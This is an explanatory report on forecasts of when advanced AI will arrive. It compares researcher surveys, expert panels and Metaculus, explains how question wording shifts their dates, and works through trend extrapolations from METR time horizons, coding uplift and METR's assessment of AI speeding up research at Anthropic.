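# How much time remains before advanced AI: why estimates differ, and whether slow institutions lengthen the window

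## What an estimate of the remaining time measures

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate how much time remains before machines can do most of what people do, or before such machines change the economy and society. Their estimates differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written in November for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive during 2027. In the same month, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person at every kind of task, probably won't arrive until 2150.

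These forecasts do not all concern the same event, and the window, meaning the time between now and some stated end point, is only as definite as that end point. Lifland and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", defined as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on it than keep a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. That covers one occupation, whereas Erdil's target is the full automation of remote work, by which he meant "literally everything". He was speaking on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, where Patel asked why this should take another 30 years. His fellow guest Tamay Besiroglu had just remarked that the answer depends on whether the AI must do most remote tasks or every one of them.

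### Capability, deployment, transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sorts end points into three successive stages. Capability begins when a system with a given ability first exists, most likely inside the company that built it, and perhaps before anyone can confirm the ability in a controlled test. Deployment begins when people use the ability widely in ordinary products and working routines. Transformation begins when that use measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

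Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. As Sarma and colleagues point out, both may be right. The computer scientist is predicting when a capability will exist, while the economist is estimating how long it will take to transform the economy. A fifteen-year gap between the two would not be unusual by the standards of earlier technologies.

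Definitions also vary within a stage. Some forecasters ask when AI will do most economically valuable work, some when it will match a typical worker in most professions, and others when it will equal the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. "Transformative AI", a common target in forecasting models, belongs to the last stage because it is defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

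The choice of end point depends on how the estimate will be used. Someone guarding against AI-assisted cyberattacks has to track what AI systems can do, because a dangerous system can do harm before most firms have adopted it. A labour ministry can follow the job market and adjust as it goes. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in 2024 wargames gave very different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

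Even forecasters who agree on an end point can disagree about when it will arrive. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a recorded conversation between two of the research group's staff, their estimates for the same milestones differ by factors of two or three. One of those milestones is sustained economic growth above 5% a year. Sarma and colleagues found more broadly that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

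### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. A complete timeline spreads probability over a range of dates, giving the chance of arrival by 2030, by 2040, and so on, with some probability left for much later or never. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mean is the average of all the possible dates, weighted by probability.

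The median and the mean can be far apart because most timelines have a long tail, with some probability spread over distant dates. If someone gives a 60% chance to arrival in 10 years and a 40% chance to arrival in 200, the median is 10 years away and the mean is 86. So it matters which one a forecaster is talking about. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, notes from a 2019 interview, records that Hanson thinks the "mean estimate" for human-level AI is long. That alone would be compatible with a median in the next decade, but the notes also record that he thinks AI is *probably* at least a century away, so his median is at least that far away too.

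A forecaster can also express a timeline as a yearly chance, the probability that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. With a constant yearly chance $p$, the probability of arrival within $n$ years is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 5% a year, this passes one half in the fourteenth year. A forecaster who keeps the yearly chance at 5% will therefore always have a median about fourteen years away, however many years pass without the milestone. For this reason, a median date that keeps receding does not necessarily indicate bad forecasting.

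A real timeline shows how much of this a single date leaves out. Scott Alexander's June 2026 blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If each date means the end of the year, his three figures imply the following.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Average yearly chance, if it has not arrived before |
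|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to end of 2027 | 25% | about 17% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | about 6% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 25% | about 6% |
| After 2045, or never | 25% | cannot be worked out |

The yearly chance starts high and then drops by about two thirds, which fits Alexander's reasoning even though the technology keeps improving. He relies on measurements of time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. That length has grown exponentially, and he thinks the trend will reach human level near the early end of his range. If it does and AGI still has not appeared, something the trend did not capture is probably delaying it, and the wait could be long. His main reason for including dates after 2045 is "residual uncertainty", the chance that he is wrong about everything.

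The median alone, 2034, leaves out nearly all of this. Alexander puts a quarter of his probability before 2028 and another quarter after 2045. A forecaster who considered AGI impossible before 2030 and certain by 2040 could give the same median. That forecaster would have no reason to prepare for AGI next year, while Alexander clearly has reason to.

The median also doesn't determine the mean. If the last 25% of his probability centres on 2060, the mean is about 2040, but if it centres on 2200, the mean is about 2075. Neither figure matches the scenario he finds most likely, in which AGI arrives in 2031.

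The spread also shows how his view should change. If 2027 ends without AGI and he has learned nothing else, he would have to remove the 25% he had placed on that period and scale up the rest. His median would then move from 2034 to around 2040, a shift he couldn't have calculated from the original median alone.

All these dates concern capability. Alexander estimates deployment separately, using the "diffusion gap" between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that *does* half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. Adding ten years to 2034 gives 2044 as a middle date for deployment, but this is rough because adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total. In his most likely scenario, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.

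He also gives even odds that, within four years of AGI, AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He estimates ten years for diffusion, so if he is right, much stronger systems will exist while firms are still working out how to use the earlier ones.

### Two meanings of takeoff

Forecasters call this later stretch the takeoff, and they use the word in two ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and measured it by the clock. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom modelled the speed with a simple ratio:

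$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A takeoff is fast if optimization power rises steeply while recalcitrance stays level or falls. Optimization power could rise steeply if, for instance, the AI begins to do the research itself.

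The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes this definition in a study for AI Impacts. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by recent standards, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calculated that growth at the pace of the previous fifty years would make the world 4.8 times richer by 2050, or double its output about every sixteen years.

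Kokotajlo looked for cases in which world output had doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the first such doubling in five thousand years. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought a slow takeoff more likely, because he expected somebody to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody built the real thing, and he expected that version to transform the world already.

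The same course of events can count as slow on one measure and fast on the other. A five-year passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would be moderate by Bostrom's measure, and Christiano could still call it slow if output had doubled over four years beforehand. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the opposite mismatch, in which AI may improve gradually but hardly show in the output figures until it is about to dominate them.

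For example, suppose the AI-driven part of the economy starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. About four and a half years in, the whole economy doubles over the next year, after growing by only about two thirds in the previous four. The takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

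Neither measure determines when human-level AI will arrive. Someone may expect it next year with a slow takeoff afterward, or in a century with a fast takeoff.

### Three sources of delay

People who argue that the window is longer than some forecast allows may mean any of three things. The technology may be harder to build than the forecaster thinks. Society may be slow to use it once it exists. Or people may deliberately hold it back.

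Technical difficulty delays capability and everything that follows from it. Bostrom considered it the main reason AI had progressed more slowly than its pioneers expected. Most of Alexander's own reasons for a later date are of this kind. AI might need a way of learning continuously that current workarounds cannot provide, a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress more than he expects, and progress might get harder near the top of the human range, where there is less training material.

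Slow uptake delays diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to routine use, and so delays the transformation of the economy. It has no direct effect on when a capability first exists. Some of the delay comes from social inertia, the time that organisations, laws and skills take to change, however capable the technology is. Alexander attributes almost all of his probability of a diffusion gap longer than ten years to regulation, but notes that regulation has delayed even the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only about five years. A licensing rule for taxis may slow AI in taxis even if nobody meant it to slow AI, so it counts as slow uptake rather than deliberate restraint.

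Governments or companies can slow AI at any stage, since they can limit the training of new systems as well as their release. Many published timelines leave out such limits on purpose. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their 2027 forecast, and Alexander assumes no international pause on AI research and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

The assumption matters a lot in Alexander's case, because elsewhere in the same post he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible for humans to stop. He thinks a good pause could provide 20 to 50 more years. His dates for AGI are therefore earlier than they would be if he included a pause. It is hard to say how much earlier, because he does not state whether he expects the pause before or after AGI.

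## Surveys of researchers and forecasters, and how wording moves their dates

Alexander's timeline is one person's judgment. Surveys pool the judgments of hundreds or thousands of people, so one respondent's quirks have little effect on the result. But pooling cannot correct a mistake most respondents share, and the dates depend heavily on how the organisers word their questions.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

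In October 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to about 18,500 people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They offered payment and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be more likely to reply. About 15% (2,778 people) answered, making it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal article, October 2025) reports the results. The respondents knew AI research well, but only 7.6% had thought extensively about when machines might become smarter than people.

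In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked about human-level performance in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour applies the same standard to every *occupation*. Different respondents answered the two questions, 1,714 on HLMI and 774 on full automation.

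The answer format varied too. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 for full automation. The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves year by year. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation. AI Impacts had asked nearly the same questions in 2016 and 2022.

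| Survey year | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI date moved by one year between the first two surveys and by thirteen over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for full automation moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The last two surveys shared 32 questions about tasks such as folding laundry, and those dates moved earlier by an average of one year. Developments that moved these dates so little seem too small to explain a 48-year shift for full automation, so part of that shift probably comes from how loosely people hold opinions about the distant future.

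The journal article is recent, but the opinions in it date from October 2023. Sarma and colleagues still described the survey as the most recent large expert survey in their early 2026 RAND review. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, mentioned a newer round from 2024 with results "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and the median dates differ between the two formats. They should be the same, since both formats describe the same probability curve.

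| What respondents had to estimate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats, so the two groups should have held the same opinions on average. Respondents who had to name a year typically gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those who had to give the chance of HLMI by a set time typically answered 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. When the team combined the answers within each format, the 50% point was 17 years away (about 2040) in the first format and 34 years away (about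 2057) in the second.

Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues weight them equally, which makes 2047 a compromise between two quite different answers.

### The 69-year gap

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. The dates for HLMI and full automation should therefore be close together.

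Sarma and colleagues write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". On that reading, the researchers surveyed expect society to need about seven decades to put human-level AI to work, which is an expert estimate of social inertia.

Both definitions in the survey include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the wording does not support attributing the gap between 2047 and 2116 to slow adoption. Labour counts as fully automated once machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Someone who expected such machines in 2047, but expected employers not to use them until 2116, should have answered 2047 to both questions.

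Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction and counted adoption as part of "full automation", even though the definition excludes it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suspected this after trying out the questions on test respondents, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but nobody has measured how many people did so. The gap may therefore include some expectation of slow uptake, but it can't be used to estimate how slow the uptake will be.

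Another difference is that the team told only the HLMI respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the others may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This could hardly explain most of the gap. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the averaged answers give full automation a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI slightly more than 50%. If both groups had the same milestone in mind, disruption would explain this difference only if respondents put its chance at around 60% by mid-century.

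The order of the questions may matter more. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases first could have pushed their dates later. The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. This is some evidence against another suggestion, that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks.

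Respondents may also consider an occupation more than the sum of its tasks. A hospital manager, for example, decides which tasks need doing and answers for the result, so someone might think a machine could do each task on a list and still not hold the job. But deciding what to do next is also a task, so this explanation works only if respondents had short, well-defined tasks in mind.

Carelessness explains less of the gap between the two questions. In the 2023 data, 196 people gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved later, which is inconsistent because a milestone reached by an earlier deadline has also been reached by a later one. The survey team removed those answers. Careless errors should also affect both questions in much the same way, so they can't easily produce a gap of more than sixty years in the same direction in three surveys running.

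Robin Hanson concludes more broadly that answers this inconsistent deserve little trust. The inconsistency is real, but it lies in the profession as a whole rather than in any one respondent, because the two questions went to different random samples of the same researchers. Grace and colleagues largely concede Hanson's point. They write that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording change the answers a lot, even the average answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide. Grace recommends treating the dates as rough estimates.

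The objection weakens the dates more than the direction of change. Forecast dates for HLMI and full automation both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the question format that produced the later HLMI dates in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022.

The 69-year gap also applies only to the median. At a 10% chance, the two milestones are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. At an 80% chance, they are more than seven centuries apart, at 2110 and 2843, in Adamczewski's recalculation with the original method. The gap varies this much because opinion on full automation is split. Adamczewski found that one large group gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100, while another gave probabilities near certainty. The average crosses 50% when the two groups roughly balance, so a fairly small number of people changing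 sides can move that date by decades. The crossing can fall in 2116 even if few respondents thought that date likely.

Adamczewski's remedy is to treat the two questions as one, giving them equal weight. With his method of averaging, the combined forecast has a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement, and acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead. He combines them anyway for a practical reason. Among 20 articles citing the survey, he found seven that reported either date, and six of those gave only the earlier one, 2047.

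### A standing panel of experts and forecasters

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). At its launch in 2025, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. It also included 60 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments on world affairs) and about 1,400 members of the American public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey.

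In the first three surveys, the economists on the panel were no more sceptical than the computer scientists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would have produced about 20.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and published in June. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance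 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is the median only for futures in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the median across all futures would fall roughly in the late 2050s.

The panel's date is also surprisingly late compared with the 2023 survey. Researchers in that survey put HLMI at 2047, even though it is a much harder target, covering physical work and requiring machines to be both better and cheaper at everything. The panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, but its experts differ little by profession, so membership may not be the main reason. The wording is another possible reason. A system that a company has built but not released would not meet the panel's definition,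 and the date would be later still if panellists were slow to agree that a released system qualified. The institute also describes its target inconsistently. In a footnote to the same results, it refers to beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is more demanding than the 90th percentile.

The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its June summary includes no answers. The summary gives forecasts for AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is the rise of humans.

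| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year of AGI, if the panel recognises it before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |
| Median year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expected level of impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected level of impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

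Superforecasters changed their forecasts the most in those nine months. In 2025 their most common first choice was a technology of the decade, and by spring 2026 it was a technology of the century. The public's forecasts hardly changed. Across all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast.

Experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8 by 2040, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The top two levels together get 35%, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the experts' dates imply. Many of them seem to expect AI to rank above electricity before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, so a late date for AGI is a poor guide to when the same people expect society to change.

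Experts forecast that the longest time horizon on software tasks, at 80% success, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

An earlier LEAP question shows how wording can mislead the people who report a survey as well as those who answer it. In its first survey, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panellists which would fit best. Like the AI Impacts questions, the scenarios concerned what AI could do, regardless of how it was used. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person about eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher.

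A critic objected that this "slow" scenario already assumed a great deal of progress and that panellists could not choose anything slower. The institute replied that the question asked for the best match, so someone who expected less could still choose the slow scenario. It also reported that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. People's views on whether the scenario assumed too much progress will depend on how fast they think AI was already moving, but the labels may well have influenced what panellists regarded as normal progress.

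According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. Another objection, made by a reader in a comment under the post, was that this result had probably been misreported. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

A panellist's forecast of the share of votes for "rapid" progress does not show how likely that panellist thinks rapid progress is. Suppose a panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of colleagues to label it "rapid". The correct answer is then 25%, although this panellist sees no chance of rapid progress. Another panellist might see a 25% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would vote "rapid", and no chance of any "rapid" votes otherwise. If that panellist reports the average expected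 vote, the answer is also 25%.

The institute asked in this way because no instrument can measure whether progress was "rapid". A later vote of the panel gives the organisers an outcome to score forecasts against, so they can reward the accurate ones. One of the report's authors at first defended calling the results probabilities, but agreed to add that panellists had chosen the best match. After further criticism, the institute revised both the report and the launch post. The corrected version states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

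### Metaculus and the effect of resolution criteria

Metaculus is a forecasting website where volunteers post probabilities and can update them at any time, so its median date can follow the news more closely than a yearly survey. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe a larger fall, from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. If the 50-year estimate dates from around 2020, the forecast has moved from about 2070 to the early 2030s.

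Framing explains this shift less easily than it explains the gap between HLMI and full automation. A fall of about four decades suggests that many people changed their minds, especially since estimates from other methods have also moved earlier. The mix of forecasters may also have changed over time, and enthusiasts may be more likely to volunteer.

A forecast date depends on the question's resolution criteria, the conditions that decide when the event counts as having happened. Metaculus has questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI, each with its own tests, and some include robotics. If a system must pass every test on a list, the date depends on the hardest one. With a robotics test on the list, an AI that could do all office work would not count until it could also handle objects, so the date would be too late for anyone interested mainly in office work. A list of narrow tests can make the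 date too early, because developers may build a system that passes all of them but still fails at ordinary jobs.

Forecast dates also depend on the stage at which a milestone counts. In their 39 questions about particular tasks, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to, so a task could count before anyone had built the system. In LEAP, AGI counts only once it is on sale and a majority of the panel recognises it. If a company completed such a system in 2031, used it only for its own research for two years and then released it, the LEAP date could be no earlier than 2033, but 2030 could be a correct answer to a question about feasibility alone.

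## Estimates of a few years

The shortest estimates mostly come from extending a measured trend, rather than from surveys of opinion. A forecaster chooses a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily, decides what level AI must reach to do AI research, and works out when the trend will reach it. The forecaster then allows for AI speeding up its own development, which brings the date forward. The measurements are the firmest part of this reasoning. The required level is largely a guess, and the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development covers little more than a year.

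### Extrapolating time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR devised to get around a common problem with benchmarks. As the blog Second Thoughts explained in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, AI systems soon get nearly everything right on any given test, and scores on a harder replacement can't continue the old trend line. METR put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by timing human experts. Its original set ranged from small pieces of software work that take a person a few seconds to research problems for which experts are given eight hours. For each AI system, METR fits a curve of success rate against human working time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%, for a stricter standard).

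The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's horizons as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is about seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every five months or slightly less. METR first estimated one doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2024. Its revised estimate for the period since 2023 is one every four months or slightly more.

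Suppose the best AI system can now do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and that AI can take over AI research once it can do tasks that take a person a work-year, or about 2,000 hours. The length of the tasks it can do has to grow 125-fold, which is about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, this will take 28 months, until the spring of 2029. If each takes seven months, it will take 49 months, until early 2031.

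METR can at least measure the doubling time. Nobody has measured the 2,000 hours, and other choices give quite different answers.

| Task length at which AI can take over AI research | Wait at one doubling every 4 months | Wait at one doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 14 months | 24 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 41 months | 72 months |

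The threshold could reasonably be set lower or higher than a work-year. A researcher's year consists largely of shorter jobs, so a system that did week-long tasks very reliably might be able to do a year's work by splitting it up. But a system could complete half of all well-specified year-long tasks and still be bad at deciding which projects are worth a year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon would be enough to automate even the coding part of the work, or whether any finite horizon would be.

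People also disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upward. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. Infinitely many such doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would be infinite by then. A bend too slight to notice in a few years of data can therefore matter more than whether the target horizon is one work-year or ten.

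METR's task set no longer measures the best models well. To estimate a system's time horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. Once a system succeeds at nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few of the longest tasks, and an error in how long one of them takes a person can shift it a lot. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, and expected to make more changes to keep up. But adding longer tasks is expensive, because someone has to find out how long each one takes a person, and for a task at the 2,000-hour threshold that could mean paying an expert for a year.

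### Extrapolating the speed-up in coding

For these reasons, the AI Futures Project had begun using another measure by August 2026, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up the leading AI company's engineers. The project prefers this measure for dating its first milestone, an "automated coder", meaning an AI so useful that the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1.

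Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. Growth from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The required uplift is still a judgment, but Lifland and colleagues consider it much less uncertain than the required time horizon.

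The doubling time is more of a problem. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to correct for an unusually strong model at the end of the period, then lengthened it further, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower. With a doubling time of three and a half months instead of five, the same calculation gives late 2027. These estimates all relied on people's impressions of how much AI was helping them. An independent measurement of the research itself would be much better evidence, and METR published one in November.

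### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, between August 12 and October 29. They examined test scores, training records, computing power and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

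The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The trend includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October.

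METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) did not cause the acceleration. Discussing the report in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

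Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that this would change soon. It also saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, it changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in that conclusion.

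### How AI speeds up its own development

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). An AI system's overall capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Call them $g_c$ for compute and $g_a$ for algorithms. If AI leaves $g_c$ unchanged and the total doubles, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

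$$\frac{2(g_c+g_a)-g_c}{g_a} = 2+\frac{g_c}{g_a}$$

This is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra experiments, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra therefore estimates that labour would have to increase roughly tenfold, as if every researcher at Anthropic could do ten days' work in one. She calls this estimate very uncertain.

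Faster research produces better models, and better models speed up research again. Suppose the pace doubles each time AI advances by as much as it used to in two years. After the first doubling, the next such advance takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. In theory, an unlimited number of these advances would fit into two years. This is the reasoning behind the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at an ever faster rate. If each advance is harder than the last and AI's help doesn't grow enough to compensate, the pace levels off or falls.

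Tom Davidson, who has built models of this loop, examines it step by step in *Updates from METR report* (2026). A better model has to provide much more research labour, that labour has to yield more effective research, and the research has to produce a better model. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first step, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful work. He finds much less evidence that adding labour will keep increasing research if computing power is fixed. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that compute would block any large gain from extra labour, but not a shortage of compute somewhat later, which he had always considered more plausible.

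Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. The evidence for early automation is stronger than the evidence for that acceleration.

### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

The AI Futures Project published its forecast five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI alone would raise the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number, since the measured pace is 1.9 times the historical rate and METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. If that guess is right, the pace due to AI alone would be about 1.25 times the historical rate at the low end of METR's range for the measured pace and 2.6 times at the high end.

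The result surprised the group. In August, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
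| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how much of each research task AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of capability | How much more help each added point on the Epoch index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | The feedback loop, assuming that it leads to an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
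| The project's full model | Only simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

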